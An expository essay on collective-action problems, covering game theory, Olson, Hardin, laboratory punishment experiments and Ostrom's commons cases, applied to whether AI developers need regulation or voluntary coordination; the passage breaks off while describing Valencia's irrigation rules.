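# Voluntary Coordination and Government Regulation as Solutions to Collective-Action Problems, with Application to Advanced AI

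## Why groups fail to act in their common interest, and two remedies

In a collective-action problem, every member of a group would be better off if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Examples include fishing crews who would all gain from smaller catches, factories on a shared river, and companies that would all like to test a dangerous product for longer but fear losing the market to whoever tests least. The two broad remedies are voluntary coordination, in which the parties agree on the restraint themselves without government compulsion, and regulation, in which a public authority sets the rule and backs it with legal penalties. Economists and political theorists have long argued about when voluntary coordination is enough and when regulation is necessary, and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question.

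The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with an example from ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick, *Newsweek* explained in 1969 why players still would not choose individually to wear helmets. Some were vain, many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One unnamed player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but said he did it because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said. Another player, Don Awrey, announced after seeing Green that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that people who watched the games on Boston television knew he did not.

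A column in the Taipei Times (2005) says that hockey players almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots. This goes further than Schelling's article, where the only evidence that players want the rule is one man's remark. The remark is enough for an illustration, and it also specifies that the rule would come from the league, which is not a government but can keep a player off the ice.

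### Two games that look alike

Some failures to cooperate involve no conflict of interest. If two people agree to meet at the cathedral but walk to different churches, they fail only because they lacked information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls this a coordination problem and reserves the term "collective-action problem" for cases where the parties' interests, as they see them, conflict with the common result.

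The usual model of such a conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked out in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the prison story to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists. Suppose, for example, two neighbors share a wet meadow. A day's digging takes effort worth 4 from the person who digs and improves the meadow by 3 for each neighbor. If both dig, each gains 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If only one digs, the digger loses 1 and the other gains 3. The first two rows of the table give these payoffs, and the last two give a different game.

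| Payoff to one player | The other cooperates | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: do not | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance game: cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Assurance game: do not | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, staying home leaves each neighbor 1 better off than digging, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay home and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had dug. Trust does not help, because a neighbor who is certain that the other will dig has the best chance to be a free rider, someone who benefits from others' restraint or effort without contributing.

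In the assurance game, only a lack of trust prevents cooperation. The best-known version is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag gets 2 if the other does too and 0 if not, while a hare is worth 1 either way. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice if the chance that the other hunter will do so is above one half. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. The philosopher Brian Skyrms complains in *The Stag Hunt* that social philosophers have given this game far less attention than the prisoner's dilemma.

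Schelling divided these problems mainly by whether the better outcome can hold by itself, a distinction that matters a great deal for policy. In some cases it holds once people agree on it, or even just confidently expect it. Such an agreement is self-enforcing because each party finds it worthwhile to keep without an outside enforcer, and a meeting or a public pledge may be enough to bring it about. In other cases, including the prisoner's dilemma, people need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's.

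It is often hard to tell from outside which game people are playing, as the hockey players show. If playing bareheaded gave a player an edge over opponents in helmets, the players were in a prisoner's dilemma, and a pledge to wear helmets would collapse as Awrey's did. If they went bareheaded only because they feared ridicule, they were in an assurance game, because nobody mocks a helmet that everyone wears. *Newsweek* reported both motives. Schelling adds that compulsion can itself change the payoffs. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but a baseball player doesn't look timid in the batting helmet his league requires.

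People's attitudes can also turn one game into the other. Conditional cooperators cooperate as long as they see enough others doing so, for example out of fairness or reluctance to be the only one contributing. Two such neighbors would dig if each expected the other to, even with the payoffs in the first two rows.

### Larger groups, repeated play and slow detection

Economists model larger groups with the public-goods game. Each of n members can put 1 unit into a common pot. An organizer multiplies the total by r, which is greater than 1 but smaller than n, and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. Every contribution benefits the group because r is greater than 1, but the contributor gets back only r/n, which is less than the 1 unit they put in. Each member gains r − 1 if all contribute and 0 if nobody does. A member does best as the only one who doesn't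 contribute, gaining r(n − 1)/n. The two neighbors' situation is the case where n = 2, r = 1.5, and the unit is a day's digging.

Some members of the group can sometimes gain by contributing even if the rest do not. If k members contribute, each receives rk/n, so they gain only if k is larger than n/r. With r = 2, that means at least three members out of five, or 51 out of 100. Schelling calls the smallest number that can gain in this way a viable coalition. Its members may resent the free riders, who gain more, but they are still better off than if no one had contributed.

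In a single round no member has a reason to contribute. Matters change when the group plays again and again. Suppose that all contribute as long as everyone has done so, and that all stop for good after one breach. Let δ, the discount factor, stand for what a payoff in the next round is worth as a fraction of the same payoff now. It is low when members are impatient, and also when they doubt that there will be a next round. A member who keeps contributing gets r − 1 in every round, which is worth (r − 1)/(1 − δ) in all. A member who breaks the agreement gets r(n − 1)/n once and nothing afterwards. Keeping it is at least as good when

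(r − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ r(n − 1)/n, which rearranges to δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

The threat is credible because once the others have stopped cooperating, each member does best by stopping too. But it works only if nobody knows which round is the last. If members knew, they would all cheat in that round because no one could punish them afterward. Expecting this, they would also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first.

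With r = 2, the formula gives a threshold of 0.375 for a group of five and about 0.49 for a group of 100. The threshold never rises above 1/r, or 0.5, for a group of any size. On this calculation, a hundred members need only slightly more patience than five, which is hard to reconcile with the common belief that large groups cannot cooperate. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, gets an even more favorable result. When the amount that the group must provide stays fixed, the critical value of the discount parameter falls toward zero as the group grows, because each member's share shrinks and so does the temptation not to contribute.

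But the formula assumes that members never slip and that everyone sees a breach immediately. Suppose each member fails to contribute 1% of the time, through accident or misunderstanding. The chance of at least one slip in a round is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 5% for five members and 63% for a hundred. Cooperation lasts about 20 rounds on average in the small group and fewer than two in the large one if a single slip ends it. Frequent slips also weaken the incentive to contribute, because a member has little to lose from cheating if the arrangement is about to collapse anyway. Allowing for slips raises the threshold in the condition above only from 0.375 to 0.39 for five members, but raises it above 1 for 100 members, so even perfectly patient members of the larger group would cheat.

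A large group therefore needs milder sanctions (penalties for breaking the rule). It might suspend cooperation for a while, or punish only the offender. To punish only the offender, members have to know who that is, and Schelling observed that discipline usually depends on whether people can watch individual choices or only the total. One missing contribution cuts what each member gets from the pot by 20% in a group of five, but by only 1% in a group of a hundred, a drop that members could easily mistake for bad luck.

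Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain in groups of any size. If the others notice a breach only after four rounds, the free rider collects four rounds of gains before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)). For five members, the threshold for δ rises from 0.375 to about 0.78, a far larger increase than the one from expanding the group from five members to a hundred. Monitoring, meaning any means by which those who can respond to a breach learn of it, therefore deserves at least as much attention as group size.

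### Olson on large groups

*The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), explains groups' failure to act in their common interest mainly by their size. Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Many earlier social scientists had assumed that they would. Olson's main example is an industry of many small firms that all want a higher price and could get it if they all produced less. But a firm that cuts its own output sells less and the price still falls, because its share of the market is too small to affect the price. Each firm would therefore prefer that the others cut their output.

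Olson gives three reasons why this problem gets worse as groups grow. Each member receives a smaller fraction of any benefit it produces for the group. A few members are also less likely to gain enough between them to cover the whole cost. And organizing costs more, since there are more people to find and bargain with. The exception is what he calls a privileged group, where at least one member gains so much that it would pay the full cost alone. (In the public-goods game, this would require r to be at least n.) Privileged groups tend to be small, or to have one member much larger than the rest. The large member then pays more than its proportional share and the small ones pay less, which Olson thought might explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

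Latent groups, at the other end, are so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Olson argued that they act only if members are coerced or if contributors receive something that others do not, which he called a selective incentive. A trade union, for example, might offer its members cheap insurance. Intermediate groups are small enough for members to notice one another's conduct, but no member is willing to pay for everything. Olson did not predict whether these groups would cooperate.

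According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Stated that absolutely, it is too strong, and Ostrom's own field studies found villages and fisheries that did organize themselves. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) studied a repeated game whose members are sometimes unable to contribute, and found that adding members helps cooperation in relatively small groups and harms it in relatively large ones. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, concludes that politics, technology and culture also help determine which groups can act. Olson himself allowed for such variation. His test was whether others notice what a member does, and he granted that a group could make this more likely by publishing who had paid. His claim about noticing holds up best, and group size is only a rough proxy for whether members notice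 one another's actions.

### Mutual coercion and who pays for it

An outside enforcer can do without repeated play altogether. In one round of the public-goods game a free rider saves the contribution of 1 and loses the r/n that it would have brought back, a net gain of 1 − r/n. If the enforcer catches breaches with probability q and fines them F, contributing pays when

q × F ≥ 1 − r/n.

With r = 2, the expected fine must be 0.6 times the contribution in a group of five and 0.98 times the contribution in a group of 100. If the enforcer catches one breach in ten, the fines themselves must be 6 and 9.8 times the contribution. The required expected fine stays below the contribution in a group of any size, and it does not depend on how patient the members are. The enforcer must be able to detect breaches, however, and offenders must have enough to lose. A company that owns less than the fine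 can ignore the part it cannot pay.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) made the best-known argument for this remedy in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. On a pasture open to all, each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so the herders together ruin the pasture. Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience. He argued that society forbids bank robbery rather than asking robbers to consider their responsibilities. Much like the hockey player, he wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", in which people consent to a rule because it will bind the others too.

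The standard reply is that enforcement is itself a public good. Inspectors and courts cost money, everyone benefits from them, and each member would rather let others pay. Olson argued that firms that want the government to prop up their price must first finance a lobby, and a firm that would not cut output for the common good has no better reason to pay lobbying dues. He also pointed out that even the modern state, which can appeal to patriotism, cannot fund itself through voluntary contributions and has to levy taxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes penalties as replacing one free-rider problem with another, more tolerable one, in which the group also pays for monitoring and punishment.

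Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) partly explains why the second problem should be more tolerable. If a sovereign's power will apply either to everyone or to no one, each person does better to support it. Someone who holds back alone gives something up whether or not others follow, but someone who votes for a common rule gives up nothing unless it passes, and then it binds everyone. Politicians may also do the organizing because it raises their standing. Neither reason holds for a group that cannot hold a vote and has no state to turn to. Its members have to build the enforcer from scratch, and Olson's objection applies in full.

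### The argument for regulation

In 2023, thousands of researchers and technology executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Later that year, the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued for government regulation in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*. He argued that companies that paused would lose ground to those that kept training, which would still share in any safety the pause produced. Where trust and goodwill cannot prevent this free riding, he wrote, regulation is often the only alternative, and it has to be enforceable.

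1. All members of the group would be better off if all kept to some rule, but each has a reason to break it.
2. Agreement has failed: the parties' trust, goodwill and own sanctions do not keep enough of them to the rule.
3. The state can see breaches.
4. The state can punish breaches heavily enough to make compliance worthwhile, at a cost smaller than the gain.
5. The state's rule reaches everyone whose conduct matters to the result.
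6. The state will aim the rule at the common interest.
7. Therefore the state should impose the rule.

Premise 1 states the problem. Premises 2 to 6 are factual claims that may hold in some industries but not others, so each needs to be checked case by case.

People tend to assert premise 2 too early or too late. A broken promise does not prove that agreement was hopeless, since the parties may have had poor monitoring that they could have improved. A promise that everyone keeps may also prove little if the parties would have done the same without it. Premises 3 and 4 correspond to q and F in the enforcer's condition. Observing what firms do is often the harder part for a government, because the firms know what happens inside their plants and the inspector has to find out.

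Juvshik acknowledges a problem with premise 5 in his own example: if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could continue theirs and free-ride. How much free-riding matters depends on the good. Schelling points out that if enough ships hunt whales without limit, whalers who hold back can't gain from their restraint, however many of them there are. Shipowners who split the cost of a lighthouse, however, may still benefit overall no matter how many others use it for free. Olson found the same difference between a lobby, which can tolerate some non-members, and a price cartel, which a single outsider can undermine by selling more whenever the members sell less. A race between AI developers may resemble the cartel if a developer that ignores the rule takes the market from those that follow it.

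The most common objection to premise 6 is regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. Hume thought government was a good remedy because magistrates have an interest in the welfare of most of their subjects. But Vilfredo Pareto argued that if a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one person, that person will work hard for it and the thousand will barely resist. Olson's theory supports the same conclusion, since a handful of firms can organize more easily than their millions of customers.

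Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, show that the smaller group does not always win. In their model, rival groups compete for a prize, and each further unit of effort costs a member more than the last. Doubling a group's size halves each member's share of a divisible prize. If the cost of effort rises with its square, each member contributes about half as much, and the group's total stays about the same. If all members can enjoy part of the prize in full, or if costs rise more steeply, the larger group contributes more. Esteban and Ray expect this where people campaign with their time, which is limited to 24 hours a day, but less so where they campaign with money, which large companies have. Capture remains a serious risk for rules on a rich and concentrated industry, though Pareto's arithmetic alone does not make it certain.

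Even an honest government has to pick one rule among several, and different rules favor different parties. All the firms in an industry may want a safety standard, but each wants the one its own product already meets.

The argument also has a moral gap, because showing that people would gain from a rule does not settle whether others may force it on them. Robert Nozick compared compulsory public benefits to a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. Defenders of compulsion answer with the example of a village that needs a fence against tigers. The fence would protect even those who did not help, and its benefit would far exceed the work of building it, so they argue that a villager who refuses to carry wood is behaving unreasonably. How well this reasoning applies to other rules depends on whether their benefits are as large and as widely shared. For most safety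 rules, the people at risk include many outside the industry. This strengthens the case for compulsion, and it also means that an agreement that suits the firms may not suit everyone else.

### Between the two remedies

Most real arrangements mix agreement and compulsion. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, lists government regulation, private markets and community self-organization as the main types of solution. The review finds that none of them is enough for every problem, and suggests combining them at different scales.

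The hockey league is one of many private associations that mix the two remedies. Members accept the rules by joining, and the association punishes those who break them. A profession can strike off a practitioner, and an exchange can bar a trader. This works as long as membership is worth more than what a member would gain by cheating, so expulsion is a weaker threat where members can do good business outside. Ordinary contracts are a similar mixture, because the parties choose their own terms and a court can enforce them.

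Property rights are another approach. If a village divides the commons into fenced plots and gives one to each herder, each bears all the damage from overgrazing his own plot. The state still has to enforce the boundaries, but it doesn't have to monitor herd sizes. Hardin warned that property rights do little against pollution, because air can't be fenced. He added that they can even encourage it, since a factory owner whose land runs to the middle of a stream may see no reason not to muddy the water flowing past.

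The threat of regulation can make an industry organize when nothing else would, because the government may impose rules if the parties do not restrain themselves. But Olson's logic limits the threat's effect. A new law burdens all firms in the industry, including the well-behaved ones, so avoiding the law is itself a public good for them. If each of 20 firms would lose 10 under a new law, and one firm's breach raises the chance of the law by five percentage points, the breach creates an expected loss of 10 for the industry but only 0.5 for the offender. The industry as a whole therefore has much more reason to police its members than each member has to behave. The threat should therefore work best where the industry already has a way to discipline its members, or where it has so few firms that each bears a good part of the damage it does.

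In co-regulation, the industry writes or administers the rules, and the law requires firms to join or comply. People who know the technology do the monitoring, and the legal duty covers firms that would otherwise stay out and undercut the rest. Firms can capture this system without lobbying because they already control the rules, so its success depends heavily on whether a public authority can reject weak rules or step in when the industry body ignores violations.

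Countries have no higher government to enforce agreements between them. Juvshik compares AI to climate change and concludes that enforcement would have to be global, but he notes that the United Nations has no means of enforcing the 2015 Paris climate agreement. A government can use inspectors and fines to make its own companies follow a treaty. It has no such authority over other governments, so the treaty lasts only as long as each of them finds it worthwhile.

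## Laboratory groups with and without punishment

Outside the laboratory, trust and enforcement usually change together, so it is hard to tell which one sustains an agreement. Experimenters can vary them separately. They give small groups a collective-action problem with real money at stake, allow only some groups to talk or to fine their members, and compare what the groups earn.

### Talk and fines over a shared resource

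Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this on groups of eight students. In each round, every member divided tokens between a safe outlet and a shared resource. The safe outlet paid five cents a token. The resource paid more than that if the group put in few tokens and less if it put in too many. A group's yield is the extra money it earned by putting tokens in the resource instead of the safe outlet, as a share of the most extra money it could have earned.

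Groups that could neither talk nor fine each other got 37% of the best yield when each member had 10 tokens a round. With 25 tokens each, members could overuse the resource far more heavily, and the yield fell to −3%, slightly worse than if they had left the resource alone. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports how 25-token groups did under other rules.

| Rule (25 tokens each) | Yield | Yield after fees and fines | Promises broken |
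|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | – | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – | 13% |
| Imposed fines, no talk | 39% | No gain left | – |
| One discussion, then imposed fines | 85% | 69% | – |
| Fines the group chose itself (four groups) | 93% | – | 4% |
| Offered the choice, no agreement (two groups) | 56% | – | 42% |

In the talking groups, members met face to face and agreed on a limit, then made their decisions privately at their terminals. Nobody could enforce the agreement. Members learned only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who. They scolded the unknown cheat ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and that was often enough to keep members to the agreement. When each member had only 10 tokens, and so less temptation to cheat, talking groups got close to the maximum yield and broke their promises only 5% of the time.

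In the groups with imposed fines, a member could pay between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from someone else. A purely selfish player would never pay, but members paid often, mostly to fine heavy users. A few seem to have retaliated by fining light users, whom they suspected of having fined them. The fees and fines used up everything the group had gained. These groups did worse than the talking groups, even though they could see what each member put in and the talking groups could not.

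The groups that chose their own fines did best, but they were self-selected. Groups that can agree on a schedule of fines might have cooperated well without one, so the gap between 93% and 56% probably overstates the effect of choosing a rule.

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment that tested whether a fine increases cooperation more when a group votes for it than when it is imposed. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to fine anyone who failed to cooperate with a cooperating partner. A computer randomly either followed the vote or ignored it and chose at random whether to impose the fine. Some groups therefore got the fine because they had voted for it, while others got the same fine because the computer imposed it. Participants cooperated more when the fine came from the vote, even among those who had voted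 for it.

The fine in this experiment turned the dilemma into an assurance game. A successful vote may have helped by showing players that others meant to cooperate. If so, consultation can make a rule more effective as well as fairer, though a vote among a few students is very different from a company's consent to a statute it lobbied against.

### Why contributions fall and how punishment restores them

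Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play a public-goods game in groups of four. Each member received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order, and knew which round would be the last. The experimenters kept groups together throughout in some sessions and reshuffled them after every round in others.

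| Average contribution, out of 20 | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Stable groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The decline without punishment is typical. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 such experiments in which people initially contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing.

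Conditional cooperation explains much of this. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Suppose a group of four has one free rider and three conditional cooperators, who each match the average that the other three members gave in the previous round. If the cooperators start at 10 tokens, each sees the others give 10, 10 and 0, and gives 6.7 in the next round. Their contributions shrink by a third every round and fall to about 2 tokens by the fifth, although all three would have kept giving 10 if the free rider had too.

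Punishment lets cooperators target a free rider. Without it, they can respond only by giving less, which also hurts the other cooperators. In Fehr and Gächter's game, each punishment point took a tenth of the target's earnings for the round, and a member's first point against someone cost the punisher one token. If three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 earned under full cooperation. One point from each of the other three takes away 13.2 tokens, more than the 12 gained by free riding. In the experiment, members of stable groups who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average received 6.8 points on average.

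Punishment raised contributions quickly. In stable groups, 89% of those punished for giving less than the maximum gave more in the next round, and the average increase across all such cases was 4.6 tokens. Contributions also jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment after ten rounds without it, before anyone had been punished. The earlier decline in contributions therefore can't have been due only to people learning that giving less earned them more.

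These results contradict the standard prediction that cooperation should unravel when everyone knows which round is last. Players punished even in the final round, when they could no longer gain from a free rider contributing more later. They also punished in two other sessions where no one met the same person twice. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. On a seven-point scale, people rated the anger they would feel toward someone who gave 2 at 5.7 if the others had given about 16, and at 3.8 if the others had given about 5.

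In additional sessions, Fehr and Gächter showed members what each of the others had contributed but gave them no way to punish. Contributions were no higher than when members knew only the average contribution.

Punishment raised contributions but initially lowered earnings, because both the punisher and the punished lost money. In the first round, earnings were about 40% lower with punishment than without. Stable groups earned more with punishment than without from the fourth round, and reshuffled groups only from the ninth. By the last round, earnings with punishment were about 20% higher in stable groups and 10% higher in reshuffled ones.

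### Moving to the group that punishes

If punishment is costly at first, people with a choice might avoid groups that use it. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) studied this with 84 participants in seven groups of 12. At the start of each of 30 rounds, every participant chose between two communities, each with its own public-goods game. In one, members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. The other had no sanctions.

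At first only 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions, and they earned less than those in the other community. By the last round, 93% chose it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average and earned 51.4, while participants in the other community contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria that the team had registered in advance. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, the community with sanctions had an earnings advantage too small to rule out chance, and in Oxford only 64% of participants ended in that community. Valencia met the criteria even though people in the community with sanctions contributed an average of only 10.7 tokens in the last round.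 In every laboratory, more than half of participants chose sanctions from the first round, so the initial reluctance did not replicate.

This is good evidence that people will accept penalties that also bind others, as Hardin hoped. But the two communities had separate pots, so outsiders could not undercut the cooperating group, as they can in many industries.

### When punishment does harm

Most of these experiments took place in rich Western countries. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston and Copenhagen to Muscat and Chengdu. In some cities people punished almost only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors as much as low ones, which sometimes cancelled the benefit of punishment. People punished high contributors more in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation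 and a weak rule of law.

*Anti-social Punishment*, an online summary of the study, lists seven cities where contributions stayed roughly flat when members could punish: Athens, Dnipropetrovsk, Istanbul, Minsk, Muscat, Riyadh and Samara. This was still better than without punishment, when contributions declined in every city. But peers punished the wrong people more often where the state was weak, which counts against peer enforcement as a substitute for a weak state.

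Even among people from similar backgrounds, whether punishment raises group earnings can depend on the rules of the game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports on games played online by 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions, in pairs that differed only in whether members could punish. Thirteen other features varied, including the number of players, the number of rounds and whether members could chat. In the main round of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the tokens but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. Efficiency measures group earnings, with 0 for what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 for what it earns if everyone contributes fully. In a second round with new conditions, efficiency fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could just about be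 due to chance.

The effect of punishment varied enormously around these averages. In the second round, punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of conditions and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 under another. Communication was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Longer games made punishment more effective only when members could talk, which qualifies Fehr and Gächter's finding that longer play alone turned the loss from punishment into a gain. Earlier researchers had closely studied how much damage a punisher could do for a given cost, but this hardly helped to predict the outcome.

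Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of the second round. None of them did better than a statistical model trained on the first round, and the academics did no better than the laypeople. Intuition is therefore probably not a reliable way to predict how a system of penalties will work.

These results fit older ones from Ostrom's laboratory, where fines were profitable only when players had held a single discussion beforehand. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes another experiment by Ostrom and others, in which players steered figures around a computerized landscape to harvest tokens. Communication again helped more than penalties. Talking lets members agree on what counts as a breach, so they see a fine as enforcement of a rule rather than an attack.

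Talk also has limits. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, an article from December 2024, finds that scolding is less effective than real penalties at maintaining cooperation over time. The literature as a whole supports some form of incentive. A 2025 review, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, cites two meta-analyses in which punishments and rewards both increased cooperation, but leaves open which works better. However, the experiments above repeatedly found that cooperation could rise without raising earnings.

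#### Weak rules from outside

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 2000) reports an experiment on this question in three villages in rural Colombia. Groups of eight villagers decided how much time to spend gathering firewood in a nearby forest, knowing that heavy gathering would erode the soil and spoil the local water. Some groups could discuss the problem between rounds. Others received a quota from outside, set at the level best for the group, with a fine for exceeding it.

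Enforcement was weak, as it often is in such places. In each round, the experimenter rolled a die to decide, with even odds, whether to inspect anyone, and if so drew one of the eight members by lot. Each villager therefore had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in a round. A fine would have had to be 16 times the gain from cheating to deter a purely selfish person.

Standard theory predicted that even this much enforcement would help somewhat, but the groups with the quota did worse than the groups that talked. Their members acted more selfishly than people under no regulation, who often held back more than their own interest required. Cardenas and colleagues concluded that the rule had crowded out concern for the group. People may have treated the quota as the government's problem and accepted the small risk of a fine.

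The comparison is between weak regulation and free discussion, so it is not evidence against well-enforced regulation. It does show that a government can weaken voluntary restraint by passing a rule it cannot police. If people were already restraining themselves and stop once the rule passes, inspectors have to make up for that loss before the rule does any good.

Even effective enforcers may reduce cooperation if they profit from punishing. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid uninvolved people to punish selfish players, and the punished players then contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that payment leaves the target unable to tell whether the punisher objects to the behavior or wants the money. Participants did not foresee this effect and chose incentives for severe punishment that left their own groups poorer. This suggests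 that paying inspectors a share of the fines is riskier than paying them a fixed salary.

### Larger groups

As a group grows, each member usually gets back a smaller part of what they contribute. *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) separated the effect of group size from the effect of this smaller return. It compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 in a game without punishment and, in some of the comparisons, held the personal return on each token fixed. When members got back 0.3 for every token contributed, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At a return of 0.75, size made little difference.

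So numbers alone did not destroy cooperation. But with a fixed personal return, a contribution does far more good in a large group. At 0.3 per member, one token produces 1.2 tokens for a group of four and 30 for a group of 100, and people may well be more generous when generosity achieves so much. If each token instead produces 1.2 for the group whatever its size, the personal return in a group of 40 is only 0.03. Isaac and colleagues tried this too, and groups of 40 contributed less than they had at the higher return. This is closer to Olson's industry of many small firms, and the result is closer to his prediction. (To afford such large groups, the experimenters rewarded many participants with course credit instead of cash.)

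People may also be quicker to defect in larger groups, though the evidence for this is weak because it comes from pilot experiments. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) reports that most pilot groups of five had no defectors, while groups of ten nearly always had some. If people were equally likely to defect in both sizes of group, more than a quarter of the groups of ten should have had no defectors, since a group of ten is like two groups of five. Groups of ten then punished defectors with penalties so mild that one person's punishment could not deter anyone. Members had to punish together, which made enforcement itself a collective-action problem.

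Alsobay and colleagues varied group size from 2 to 20 and found that it was not among the best predictors of whether punishment would help. Most treaties among great powers and most races between leading companies involve groups of that size, but the finding provides little evidence about an industry with thousands of firms.

### From students to firms and states

These experiments involved small sums. Fehr and Gächter's participants earned $34 on average for about two hours, including $12.50 for showing up, and the fines in Ostrom's experiments never exceeded a dollar. Students could therefore punish out of anger at little expense. A company that can gain a billion dollars by breaking an agreement has a much stronger incentive to break it, so one would expect more breaches even if its managers had the same sense of fairness. Ostrom's results are consistent with this, since groups that could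 talk broke their promises more than twice as often with 25 tokens as with 10.

The use of students matters less for the finding about talk, which held up among Colombian villagers and online workers. It is a more serious problem for the findings about punishment, because results varied so much across the 16 cities even though all the participants were students. No comparable study shows how the responses of oil companies or defense ministries to a fine vary.

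Firms and states also differ from individual participants. Managers answer to shareholders, who may not want to pay for punishing a rival. A firm that holds back while its competitors do not may lose its market and go out of business, whereas a cooperator in the laboratory earns less but still plays the next round. Talk was the most reliable way to increase cooperation in the laboratory, but it may not be fully available to firms because competition law limits what rivals may agree. States can talk freely, but they know who imposed sanctions on them and can retaliate, whereas Fehr and Gächter deliberately hid the punishers' identities.

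The experimenter also acts as a strong authority in the laboratory. In the games with punishment, the experimenter counts every contribution correctly, shows it to everyone and collects every fine, and no participant can falsify the accounts or refuse to pay. This is closer to a group using a perfectly honest court than to a group policing itself. Ostrom's talking groups cooperated without anyone to collect fines, but they still depended on the experimenter for a true count of what the group had taken.

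## Villages and fisheries that share a resource

Unlike participants in an experiment, farmers who share a canal must find out for themselves who took too much water and decide how to penalize them. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) described villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines that had managed shared resources without a government taking charge of them or dividing them into private property. The youngest of these arrangements was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. Many scholars had assumed that people would ruin whatever they shared unless a government took one of those two steps.

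### Sharing water in Valencia

Eighty-four farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia, in eastern Spain, met at a monastery on May 29, 1435, to approve a set of rules. The rules determined who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals, how to elect officials and what fines to charge. Some were already centuries old, and farmers kept revising the rules into modern times. In the 20th century about 13,500 farmers shared the water of the Turia River, most of them with less than a hectare of land.

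The right to water is tied to the land. Fields that already had irrigation when Valencia passed from Muslim to Christian rule in 1238 get a share in proportion to their area. Other fields get nothing, or get water only when there is plenty. An outsider therefore can't gain a share by buying dry land beside a canal.

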